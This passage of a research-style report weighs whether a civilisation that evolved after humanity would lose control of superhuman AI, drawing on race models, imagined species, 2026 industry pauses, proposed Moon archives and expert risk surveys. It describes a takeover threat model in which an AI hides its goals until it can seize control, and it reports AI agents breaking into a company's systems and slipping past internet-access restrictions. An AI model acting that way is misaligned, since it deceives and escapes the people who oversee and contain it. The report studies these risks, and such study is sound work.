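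This argument works only if intelligence is the last requirement to be met. Suppose a clever species lacks hands that can make tools, or lives in groups too small to preserve inventions. It might keep getting cleverer for a million years until that changes, and then start its civilisation with far more intelligence than it needs. But greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily make it more careful, because clever people can be just as competitive as others.

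Garrett (2024) asks in *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* whether superhuman AI could be a bottleneck for every civilisation, which would explain why astronomers haven't found any others. The lack of detections is weak evidence for a misaligned takeover, because an AI that took over a planet would still exist and might be easier to see than its makers. It fits better with civilisations that destroy themselves and leave no working machines, and there are many other possible explanations.

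### How a successor could do better

Natural selection makes some rivalry likely, but it doesn't determine how much. Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally closely related to humans, yet encounters between groups are much more peaceful among bonobos. In the model, lowering enmity from 0.8 to 0.3 more than doubles the leader's safety, and a difference of that size between two intelligent species doesn't seem far-fetched.

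Competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. An airline that neglected security could go out of business. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became safer too, even though critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

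Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its makers understand it so poorly. Aviation also differs in that passengers can see that a plane has crashed and choose another airline. Customers would get no such warning if a superhuman AI hid its goals until it could take over. While its AIs were weak, a successor might still benefit from market pressure for safe products, and that pressure might build lasting habits.

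Perhaps the largest improvement would come from having only one builder. Assadi names three things that could prevent competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, and weapons that favour defence so heavily that societies can ignore their neighbours. As an invented example, if a successor had a 30% chance of forming a world government before it built AI, a 30% chance of strong coordination if it didn't, and a 10% chance of a strong defensive advantage if it had neither, there would be a 44% chance that nothing checked the competition.

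Defensive weapons would help less with AI than with most dangers. A society with strong defences could take its time over alignment, but only if those defences could stop a neighbour's superhuman AI as well as its army.

No state has ever ruled all of humanity, but Assadi notes a long trend towards larger political units and suggests that faster growth in one country could allow it to conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar jump by a country that started at 15% might bring it close to total dominance. In another species' civilisation, this could happen before AI development began rather than during it. The continents will also have moved in a hundred million years, and conquest might be easier if most of the land were joined together.

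A world government wouldn't guarantee success. Rival ministries could race each other, and a single ruler who was wrong about the danger would have nobody to stop them. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, replied to Bostrom that relying too heavily on governance has its own dangers. Assadi adds that a world government could last a million years and still collapse early in the time that remains.

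Coordination between separate powers is more familiar. In the 1970s, licensed fishers in Alanya, Turkey, rotated through numbered fishing places so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. They monitored each other, with no outside authority. Countries have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These agreements were easier than one on AI would be, because people could see who was fishing where and a single cheat couldn't take over the world. But they show that even humans can escape some traps of this kind without a common ruler.

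Longer lives might make builders more patient. Suppose launching an AI now has a 50% chance of success, and waiting thirty years would raise the chance to 90%. A selfish builder cares only about how many years they will spend with aligned AI. If they have 40 years left to live, launching now gives them 20 of those years on average, and waiting gives them nine. If they have 300 years left, launching now gives them 150 and waiting gives them 243. Waiting is better for this builder if they have more than about 68 years left.

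This leaves out the possibility that aligned AI would let its makers live much longer. Every builder would then have more to gain from success, and an old builder would have a reason to hurry. Long-lived rulers may also hold grudges for centuries. So longevity would probably help, but not much if two builders distrusted each other.

Slower growth could help for a different reason. If a successor found fuels scarce, it might spend many centuries with printing presses before it had large computers, which would give its philosophers time to think about AI long before anyone could build it. But slower growth would do little good if it delayed safety research by just as much, as it would for research that requires advanced AI systems to experiment on.

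### Three imagined species

The following thought experiments are guesses about how these differences might combine. They start from present-day animals, whose descendants could change a great deal over millions of years of evolution.

A first example is a species descended from chimpanzees that has kept their social habits. Male chimpanzees patrol the edges of their territory and sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups. A civilisation with these habits would have several rival powers with high enmity, and its leaders would care intensely about rank. If falling behind made them reckless, as it did the human participants in the experiment, their AI race could be worse than ours.

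But today's chimpanzees couldn't run a city, where thousands of strangers have to live together without fighting. Their descendants would have to become more tolerant before they could have factories or laboratories. They would probably end up with a rather human mixture of cooperation and hostility, and a value of m similar to the human figure.

A colony-living species could behave much less like humans. Naked mole-rats are mammals that live in large family groups in which one female does nearly all the breeding. If their descendants built a civilisation, members of a colony might hardly care which of them finished the AI, since the whole family would benefit. Within the colony, e would be close to zero, so no one would need to cut corners to finish first.

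Ants cooperate closely with their nestmates, but many fight wars against other nests of the same species. If two such colonies had superhuman AI within reach, they would be in a two-team race with an enmity close to 1. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on whether one colony had already spread across the world. That isn't absurd, since some supercolonies of Argentine ants stretch for thousands of kilometres without internal fighting.

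A colony that spanned the world would have no rivals to race against, but it would still have to solve the technical problems of alignment. It might be worse at that than humans if its members rarely disagreed. Such a close family might treat a researcher who thought everyone else had misunderstood the AI as a nuisance, even if that researcher was the only one who was right.

A mostly solitary species, such as one descended from orangutans, would have no armies and little loyalty to any group. That might remove national rivalry, but it might also produce very many small teams, with little trust between them and nobody able to enforce a ban. If the builders were indifferent to each other, e could be low enough for this not to matter, but if each guarded a territory, e could be very high.

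The greater difficulty is that such a species might never build AI. Technology accumulates when individuals learn from many others, and building modern computers takes the cooperation of huge numbers of strangers. Solitary habits would lower r before they had any effect on m. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of other unusual social systems. A species must be good at large-scale cooperation before it can build superhuman AI, so the species least like humans in this respect may never build it.

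### A fictional civilisation that slows down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, invented a fictional world called dath ilan whose people handle the danger from AI much better. They are more intelligent than real humans on average, and far better at cooperating. After recognising the danger, they hold back progress in computing and conceal much of their history so that people won't easily rediscover the dangerous ideas. Meanwhile, a secret project works on alignment without competitors.

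Yudkowsky's fictional world is very weak evidence about what another species would do. He designed it to be competent, and a story can't show that its institutions would work. Its inhabitants are also human, so at most it suggests that human biology is compatible with much better decisions.

Dath ilan is more useful for showing what restraint might require. Its people have to notice the danger of AI before they have computers powerful enough to build it. They need to stop anybody anywhere from defecting, possibly for generations, which means they have left Bostrom's semi-anarchic condition. They also have to keep alignment research going while most of their scientists know nothing about it. This secrecy could be a serious handicap, because it would keep out some of the people most likely to find a mistake.

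A successor might have only some of these advantages. For instance, a world government might recognise the danger only after powerful computers were already in millions of homes. Having some of the advantages could still give the successor more time, and in the race model even a moderate reduction in enmity makes a large difference to safety.

### Racing and restraint in 2026

Humanity is the only species anyone has observed close to this point. As of 2026, it has raced a lot, but it has also shown more restraint than the most pessimistic models would predict.

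In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it promises to take as its models become more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

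OpenAI did pause training several times. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI says it then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, after an agent slipped past restrictions on its internet access, the company stopped other training and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in the same period.

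OpenAI made these costly decisions without waiting for its rivals to do the same, so they don't fit a simple model in which every firm always runs at full speed. However, the decisions followed incidents, and the summer pauses lasted only weeks. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. If alignment needs decades of unhurried work, pauses of this length make little difference by themselves.

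On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, that the industry should coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries should cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Neither company committed to slowing down alone. In the simplified model of a moratorium, builders would behave this way if they preferred mutual restraint but didn't trust the others to join.

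In the White House accord of 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed on internal controls and outside auditors. This was a partial step towards a joint commitment, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats it as a test case for a model of racing. Firms find it harder to pace themselves when they can't see each other's capabilities, so auditors could help if they gave companies reliable information about each other. But auditing a company's safety controls doesn't limit how fast it develops AI.

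Governments also have reasons to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable. Regulation can sometimes stop companies within a country from cutting corners, but no authority can do the same between the United States and China. Pachocki's November proposal that developers agree on limits has the same weakness unless Chinese developers accept it or the two governments enforce it.

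The American companies behaved this way while showing little of the hatred that a high e might suggest. Their leaders agreed in public that the pace was dangerous, but still made any large slowdown depend on what others did. A successor with gentler instincts might take similar risks if it had just as many companies and countries, while one with human instincts might avoid them if it had a single AI project.

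## What a successor would inherit from humanity

Unlike humanity, a successor of any species would come after another civilisation. Humans began industry with untouched coal seams and no sign of anyone before them. A successor might inherit less coal, some ruins, and perhaps a deliberate warning from humans.

What a successor inherited would depend on when it arrived. Descendants of chimpanzees might build cities within a few million years, and they would find used-up mines and a lot of rubbish. Descendants of raccoons might need 100 million years, by which time new coal would have formed and nearly all the rubbish would be gone. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon*, consider the later date more likely. The earlier one requires a catastrophe that kills every human but spares the great apes, and many germs dangerous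 to humans could also infect other species.

### Fuel and metal

Since the mid-18th century, humans have released more than half a trillion tons of carbon by burning coal, oil and gas. The figure comes from Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, who asked whether anyone could detect an industrial civilisation that had existed on Earth many millions of years ago. (They named the idea after some intelligent reptiles in *Doctor Who*, and they strongly doubt that there ever was such a civilisation.)

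A rough calculation shows how quickly nature might replace this fuel. Suppose the ground held about 5 trillion tons of usable carbon before industry began, and this had built up evenly over the 400 million years since complex life spread on land. That is 12,500 tons a year, so humans have burned about 40 million years' worth. Suppose also that erosion removes 30 metres of rock from a typical upland every million years. These are round numbers, and the true rates vary a lot from place to place.

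| Time after extinction | New carbon, as a share of what humans burned | Rock removed from uplands | Human objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 2.5% | 30 metres | Some still recognisable |
| 10 million years | 25% | 300 metres | Very unlikely to be found |
| 100 million years | 250% | 3 kilometres | Almost none |

Dead plants first form peat, which needs millions of years under other sediment to become good coal. Oil forms only where the remains of tiny sea creatures are heated deep underground. A successor that arrived after one million years would therefore find new peat but hardly any new coal. But older deposits would have continued to mature, and erosion would have uncovered seams that human miners never reached. Humans have burned only about a tenth of the total on these assumptions. An early successor would have fuel, but not the thick seams near the surface that made coal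 cheap for humans.

Burning fossil fuels may also help to replace them. When a lot of carbon enters the air, the climate warms, more nutrients wash into the sea, and parts of the sea can run out of oxygen. Dead plankton then sinks into the mud without rotting, and the mud can eventually become a source of oil. Two large episodes of this kind in the age of the dinosaurs each lasted about a million years. Schmidt and Frank suggest that one industrial civilisation could create the fuel for another in this way. The oceans have already lost about 2% of their oxygen, but nobody knows how far the loss will go.

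Metals are a smaller problem because using them doesn't destroy them. Iron rusts into iron oxide, which is what most iron ore is. An early successor might find buried cities easier to mine than natural rock, since humans have concentrated copper and aluminium there. Over tens of millions of years, erosion would scatter most of this metal or sediment would cover it, but volcanic activity would also form new ores. A late successor would probably be about as well supplied as humans were.

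### Whether scarce fuel would delay AI, and whether delay would help

Civilisations can start industry without coal, but it is hard to expand. People smelted iron with charcoal for thousands of years, and water can drive machines and generate electricity. But by the mid-19th century, replacing the coal burned in England and Wales with firewood would have required a woodland larger than the two countries combined. A civilisation that depended on wood and rivers might stay small and poor for hundreds or thousands of years before it could afford to make computer chips.

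That would give it longer to develop courts, treaties and perhaps a world government before it had anything dangerous to govern. The extra time probably wouldn't advance alignment theory much, since research that needs advanced AI systems would still have to wait for them, and even research that doesn't might start late. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue a purpose its makers hadn't intended, but very few people worked on the problem until AI systems began to look powerful.

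Expensive energy could matter more once AI development had begun, because large AI systems need a lot of electricity. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related point in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2019). He thought it would be safer if AI progress depended mainly on computing power and less on clever ideas. Anyone building a powerful system would then need a large share of the world's computers, which would make it easier to see who was competing and get them to negotiate. He also thought progress would be more gradual, leaving more time between the first obvious alignment problems and the first catastrophic ones.

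A successor short of energy might be in that position, but it might also spend centuries improving its algorithms on small computers and then learn to make cheap solar panels, in which case its AI could become much more capable within a few years. Christiano worried about a similar sudden jump if humans invested little in AI until they saw that it could replace workers, and then invested a lot at once. He thought that speeding up all AI progress equally would make little difference to alignment. Scarce fuel therefore seems unlikely to change m much, and we can't be confident whether it would raise or lower m. A successor 100 million years from now may not be short of fuel at all.

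### What would survive in the ground

Land surfaces don't last long by geological standards. The oldest large one, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. Cities cover less than 1% of the planet, and later geologists would see only the tiny part of our old ground that happened to be exposed or drilled. Schmidt and Frank conclude that finding objects or skeletons from a civilisation more than about 4 million years old is unlikely. Fossils are also rare. Of all the dinosaurs that ever lived, collectors have found only a few thousand nearly complete specimens, and a species that existed as briefly as *Homo sapiens* has so far might leave none.

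Mud on the sea floor preserves a better record. It builds up by a few centimetres every thousand years at best, so three centuries of industry would leave a layer about one centimetre thick. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for traces of alien technology, gives the same thickness for all of humanity's pollution. Burrowing animals might spread the layer over a few centimetres. Even this record is temporary, because the ocean floor slowly sinks back into Earth's interior, and the oldest sediment still on it is about 170 million years old.

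The layer would contain unusual carbon from burnt fuel, nitrogen from fertiliser, and extra lead, chromium and gold. Nearby fossils would show rats and cats suddenly appearing almost everywhere while many large mammals disappeared. But a geologist could explain much of this without a civilisation. About 56 million years ago, a natural release of carbon warmed Earth by 5 to 7°C and changed the sediment in nearly all the same ways. Human emissions seem faster, but geologists can rarely tell whether an event that old took two centuries or several thousand years.

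Some materials would be harder to explain as natural. Plastic might last in deep mud, though nobody has shown that it lasts for millions of years. Factories often make complex molecules in both left-handed and right-handed forms, whereas living things almost always make only one. A nuclear war could leave plutonium-244, which has no known natural source except exploding stars. Its half-life is 80.8 million years, so 42% would remain after 100 million years.

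These clues might come too late to affect AI. Human scientists first noticed the carbon spike from 56 million years ago in 1991, about half a century after the first electronic computers. A successor might see humanity's satellites sooner. Some in high orbits could stay up for billions of years, although small meteorites would gradually wear them down.

### What ruins would teach

A successor that identified the layer would learn that a global civilisation can end, which might make it more careful in general. If it found plutonium, it would have good reason to fear nuclear war. If a pandemic had ended humanity, the signs of industry would stop and the successor might never learn why. In neither case would it learn anything about the danger from AI.

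The ruins could even mislead a successor about AI. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that if another civilisation is able to evolve, humanity was probably destroyed by something less advanced, before it could build AI. A successor's archaeologists could work this out too, and some might wrongly conclude that civilisations die from war and disease but never from AI. A planet whose first civilisation had lost control of its AI would probably have no archaeologists to study the ruins.

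### Leaving a warning on purpose

Humans could leave a message for a successor civilisation. In *Sending a message to the future* (2018), Christiano estimated very roughly that a project costing about $10 million could reduce the badness of non-AI extinction by about 1/300. The estimate assumes that the project goes well, and it excludes extinction caused by AI because a hostile AI would probably leave nobody to read the message.

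The expected-value formula for extinction shows what a reduction of that size would require. This calculation is illustrative and isn't Christiano's. Suppose r is 0.4, v and m are both 0.5, and u is zero. Extinction is then worth 0.10, which is 0.90 less than a human-run future, and 1/300 of that loss is 0.003. Lowering m by one percentage point adds 0.002 to the value of extinction, so the message has to lower m by 1.5 points on average, including the cases in which nobody finds it.

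Suppose there is a 25% chance that a successor finds the message in time, a 60% chance that it then understands it, and a 50% chance that it then believes the warning and can act on it. The chance of all three is 7.5%. To lower m by an average of 1.5 percentage points, the message would have to lower it by 20 points in those cases, for example from 50% to 30%. That is a lot to expect from a message, though a smaller reduction would be enough if the message also raised r by helping the successor avoid a nuclear war.

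If Christiano's figure is right, the project would be good value for addressing a risk that threatens the whole future. If the chance of non-AI extinction this century is 1%, for instance, making such an extinction 1/300 less bad is worth as much as lowering its chance by 0.0033 percentage points. At $10 million, that is about $3 billion per percentage point.

Christiano told Wiblin and Harris that he would want the message to warn its readers about alignment, with words like "You probably aren't thinking about it now, but FYI, be aware." He thought that knowing an earlier civilisation had considered the problem carefully and taken it seriously could put the people working on it in a completely different position. He also suggested including advice on institutions that would make a civilisation less likely to destroy itself, though he was less sure that this would work. He said the senders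 could also change the path of the readers' technology by choosing which achievements to explain.

To decide what to include, we could ask what we would tell people in 1700. They might benefit from social science that helps keep the peace and a list of research questions to start on early. We would be wise to leave out anything that helped them build weapons sooner.

The alignment advice could be wrong. Christiano said in the same interview that he had reached many mistaken conclusions about alignment six years earlier. He used to think that an AI would need to understand exactly what humans wanted over the very long term. By 2019 he thought it could be enough for an AI to respect people's short-term preferences and leave them able to correct its course. If he had buried his advice in 2013, a successor might have spent decades on a harder problem than it needed to solve, so a list of open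 questions would probably stay useful for longer than a list of answers.

### An archive on the Moon

Turchin and Denkenberger would put the message on the Moon, mainly in the hope that a successor would use it to bring humans back. Their archive would contain human DNA, a large sample of human culture, and information about how humanity died. They describe this as a trade in which the successor gets help with its own survival and recreates humanity in return. However, the successor could take the information and ignore the request.

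Recreating humans wouldn't help the successor align its AI, so the warning matters more to its odds. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the successor to recreate humans only after it had mastered powerful AI, because it would want to be sure that humans and their data were safe. They accept that bringing humans back would add much less value than having a civilisation at all.

The Moon is a good place to store things because it has no weather and its crust doesn't move. Tiny meteorites wear away only 2 to 4 centimetres of its surface every 100 million years. Larger ones are a bigger danger. A one-kilogram meteorite should hit any given ten-metre square about once in 25 million years, leaving a crater about a metre wide. A data disk buried several metres down would probably survive for hundreds of millions of years. Researchers have made suitable disks from tungsten and silicon nitride, and one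 the size of a DVD could hold around 100 gigabytes, enough for many thousands of books.

Humans may not know what is going to kill them until the last few days. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore propose a device on the Moon that would record about 100 kilobytes of news from Earth every day. If the transmissions stopped, the device would drop the final disk into a hole and bury it. The disk would help a successor work out what went wrong, but if a pandemic killed humanity, the last news would be about the pandemic, so any warning about AI would have to be stored there beforehand.

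### Finding the message in time

Durable storage seems easier than getting the message to someone before they build AI. In 2018, someone asked online for ways to send 100 megabytes 500 million years into the future, with at least a 25% chance that a civilisation like humanity's in 1900 would find it. On Earth, the ground would have moved by then. One suggestion was to bury the message in the enormous iron deposits around Kursk in Russia. People noticed their magnetism in the 18th century, and another industrial species would probably look for iron too. But the area already has so much magnetic rock that the senders would need a very odd magnetic pattern to get anyone's attention.

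The senders could mark the place on the Moon with craters. A crater would have to be about 500 metres across to be visible from Earth through a one-metre telescope. Making one would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile weighing many thousands of tons, and Turchin and Denkenberger think an obvious arrow would need at least ten craters. Humans had telescopes that good by the early 20th century, so they would have seen such an arrow decades before they had computers.

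A successor probably wouldn't notice a cheaper arrow made of craters 5 to 10 metres wide until it had spacecraft. That might still have been early enough for humans, who landed on the Moon in 1969, about half a century before AI systems could hold a good conversation. But small craters can take a long time to find. One of the rocket stages that the Apollo programme deliberately crashed into the Moon left a crater about 40 metres wide, which nobody found until 2016. A successor might also develop good computer chips long before rockets, or have no interest in space.

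Adding a small disk to a lander that is already being sent would cost around $1 million, but Turchin and Denkenberger call the chance that one such message would succeed minuscule, because it would most likely be lost. A lander built for the purpose could easily cost $1 billion. If achieving Christiano's 1/300 requires spending that much, the price in the earlier example rises from $3 billion to $300 billion per percentage point.

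### Understanding it

People have thought about this problem most in connection with nuclear waste, which will stay dangerous for tens of thousands of years. Science News' *Dear Future Earthlings* reports that warnings about the waste need both a durable material and a language that lasts. Even human readers may not understand them. Scholars still can't read Linear A, a script used in Crete less than 4,000 years ago. Members of a successor civilisation might communicate partly by smell, and a flat picture might mean little to them.

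Turchin and Denkenberger suggest teaching a human language with pictures and films. Others have designed artificial languages that start from mathematics and are meant to make sense to anyone who knows some physics. A reader of *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, an online proposal to broadcast a warning into space, asked whether physicists who had never seen such a language could decipher it without help. Testing this seems sensible, and would be cheap compared with a Moon mission. Success at breaking codes isn't good evidence that a successor could decipher such a language, because a codebreaker usually knows what kind of message to expect.

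A buried archive could include thousands of labelled pictures to help successors decipher it, and generations of their scholars could work on it. I expect they would eventually decipher writing about simple things, but writing about alignment would be harder.

A picture of a virus beside a dead body might work as a warning about disease. It is much harder to draw a machine that behaves well while its makers test it and then pursues a different goal.

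### Believing it and acting on it

A successor might understand every word of a message from humanity and still treat it as a curiosity. In *Showing Off to the Universe*, Wolfram describes seeing little wooden models that Egyptians had buried with a king for use in the afterlife. The models survived, but they ended up in a museum.

A successor would have reasons to doubt humanity's warning about AI. Humans would have died of something else, so they would be warning about a disaster they had never seen, and their own experts had disagreed about how likely it was. If the message also asked the successor to recreate humans, sceptics could suspect that the senders had exaggerated the danger to make human help seem more valuable. Still, a message from an extinct civilisation would be one of the greatest discoveries in the successor's history, and its scientists would probably take it more seriously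 than a warning from a colleague.

A civilisation that believed the warning might still race to build AI, as humans have done despite warnings from the people building it. Countries might also fight over the archive. If only one country could reach the Moon, it might keep the contents secret and use the science to get ahead. In the race model, a larger lead allows the leader to take more precautions, so this could reduce the risk, but only if the leader believed the warning and its rivals couldn't steal the archive.

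### Whether a message could do more harm than good

The most serious objection is that a warning about AI also reveals that AI is possible. One commenter on *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* imagined aliens who first thought of building an artificial mind when they received the warning, and then built one before humans did. A successor with computers would probably think of AI anyway, but knowing that an earlier species had made machines that could talk and write programs would show it that the research was worth funding.

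A large archive would give a successor much more information. Turchin and Denkenberger want to include scientific data and a snapshot of the internet, which would contain detailed explanations of how to train neural networks. This may be useful for recreating human culture, but it could also save a successor decades of work on AI. Readers might follow the engineering instructions long before they understood the arguments about alignment, since they could check the instructions by building something and seeing whether it worked.

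If Christiano is right that the overall speed of AI progress matters little for alignment, a message that sped up AI and alignment research equally might do little harm. The danger is that it would speed up only AI. Suppose the message lowers m by 10 points for a successor that understands the warning, but raises it by 5 for one that understands only the engineering. If the second outcome is twice as likely as the first, the message does no good on average, however little it costs.

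Senders could reduce this danger by leaving out the technical details and making the warning easier to find than the rest of the archive. They could also put the larger archive somewhere that only a very advanced civilisation could reach. A short message would be easier to copy and might be readable without a computer. But it would contain less evidence that its senders knew what they were talking about, and a successor might need that evidence before it agreed to slow down.

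## What humanity's record says about a successor's odds

If the causes of failure are mostly shared, a successor's chance of losing control of its AI should be close to humanity's. That chance could still be small. Children everywhere find learning to walk hard for the same reasons, and nearly all of them succeed. If aligning superhuman AI is equally hard for every civilisation and 98% of them manage it, humanity and a civilisation descended from raccoons each have a 2% chance of failure, and m is low.

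Someone who argues that a later species would only repeat humanity's mistake therefore needs to show both that alignment is about equally hard for the two species and that it is very hard. The technical arguments mostly support the first claim. For example, no builder would get a second attempt, but that doesn't show that the first attempt is likely to fail.

Humanity's record can't settle the second claim yet. AI systems have broken into companies' computers and ignored instructions, but as far as anyone knows, none has gained lasting control of anything. The lack of a takeover so far isn't reassuring, because nobody has yet built a system clearly capable of one.

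### How likely people think a human failure is

Without a record, we have to rely on opinions. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3% in the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio also reports that 51% of respondents in that round gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

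Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. That may well have raised the estimates, but it doesn't obviously explain why the median doubled in the next round. AI Impacts also thinks its sample includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

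Several people from those companies have given higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss in an interview for a series by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to be interviewed.

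Older estimates from people who worry about AI were often around 10%. In 2020, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about one in ten. Christiano's rough figure in 2019 was also about 10%. He told Wiblin and Harris that year that people would more likely than not find a good way to make AI systems do what we want, and that there was a reasonable chance of this even if nobody worked on it out of concern for the long term. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a later estimate from him of 46%, but notes that people mean different things by "doom", so the two figures may not answer the same question. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

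Estimates on the same list range from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Part of the disagreement may come from what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. But people who already worry about AI could also be more likely to read about its safety, so this finding doesn't show which group is right.

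Asking language models about the risk doesn't help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models learned from human writing, including the surveys and the arguments about them, so their answers are hardly independent of one another.

None of these figures is exactly the chance of a misaligned takeover if humans build superhuman AI. Some include disasters that people cause on purpose with AI, and most allow for the possibility that nobody builds superhuman AI in time. Estimates of extinction alone leave out any takeover that people survive. One AI safety researcher put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague who thought a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying those figures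 gives about a 9% chance of a takeover that leads to extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may therefore think a takeover is several times as likely.

The precision of some of these numbers is no reason to trust them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

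### How much one failure would teach

An actual AI takeover would be much better evidence than a survey. How much we could learn from it about a successor's odds depends on why we were uncertain beforehand. The formula below is original to this report, and the figures are calculated from invented inputs, except where a survey is mentioned.

Suppose every civilisation that builds superhuman AI has the same chance of a misaligned takeover, F, but nobody knows F. Let p be the mean of its possible values, weighted by how likely we think each one is, and let s² be their variance, a measure of how spread out they are. Before any civilisation has tried, the chance that the first one fails is p.

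If F were known, the chance that two separate civilisations both failed would be F². Since it isn't known, we take the average of F², which is p² + s². Dividing by p, the chance that the first fails, gives the chance that the second fails given that the first did:

p + s²/p

Suppose someone is 90% confident that alignment is easy, with a failure rate of 0.02, and 10% confident that it is hard, with a failure rate of 0.8. Then p, the chance that humanity fails, is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.10. A human failure is 40 times as likely if alignment is hard, so seeing one would raise this person's confidence that it is hard from 10% to about 82%. The chance that a second civilisation also fails would rise from about 0.10 to about 0.66.

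A second person might also start at 0.10 because they are sure that every civilisation has exactly that chance of failing. Perhaps they understand the problem well and think the outcome depends on luck. Their s² is zero, so a human failure would not change their estimate for the next civilisation. Both people would give the same answer to a survey, but after a takeover the first would put a successor's chance of failure at 66% and the second would still put it at 10%.

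A confident pessimist would also learn little from humanity's failure. If someone gives a 90% chance to a failure rate of 0.95 and a 10% chance to a rate of 0.5, their probability that a successor fails is already about 0.91, and a human failure raises it only to about 0.93. People who think alignment is probably easy but might be extremely hard would change their minds most.

We can very roughly estimate the size of the effect by treating disagreement between experts as if it were one person's uncertainty. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their mean estimate was 34%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Putting these into the formula gives 0.34 + 0.24²/0.34, or about 51%.

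This calculation is flawed because the question wasn't limited to AI, most of the group had already decided that the risks deserved attention, and part of their disagreement was probably about humans specifically, which would tell us less about another species. On the other hand, each person's answer was an average over possibilities they were unsure about, so the real spread is wider than the spread of the answers. Still, the calculation shows that ordinary expert disagreement is enough to make one failure quite informative, even if nobody holds an extreme view.

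### When the causes are local

The formula assumes that humans and their successor have the same failure rate. If humans might also fail for reasons specific to them, a human failure is weaker evidence about other civilisations.

Suppose alignment is easy or hard with the same probabilities as before, but humans also have a separate chance of failing from a local cause that the successor doesn't share, such as an unlucky rivalry between two governments. Before taking any human failure into account, the successor's chance of a takeover is 10% in every row.

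| Chance that a local cause makes humans fail | Overall chance that humans fail | Chance that alignment is hard, given that they did | Successor's chance of failure, given that they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 82% | 66% |
| 10% | 19% | 44% | 36% |
| 30% | 37% | 23% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 16% | 15% |

The more prone humans are to fail, the less we learn from their failure about a successor's odds. Similarly, we learn less about how dangerous a bend is when a drunk driver crashes there than when a careful driver does.

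A successor's odds could be poor even if human failure would be local, because the successor could have local problems of its own. Suppose it has a 30% chance of failing for some reason unrelated to humanity's. In the third row, its total chance of failure is then 37% before any human failure and 44% after one. Its prospects are fairly poor in both cases, mostly for reasons unrelated to humanity's failure.

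The formula can be generalised to cases where the two civilisations' failure rates are only partly related. If both rates have mean p and variance s², and their correlation is ρ, the chance that the second civilisation fails given that the first did is p + ρs²/p. With a correlation of 0.5, the first example gives 0.38 instead of 0.66. The correlation could be negative if whatever made humans bad at alignment tended to make other species good at it, but I can't think of a convincing example.

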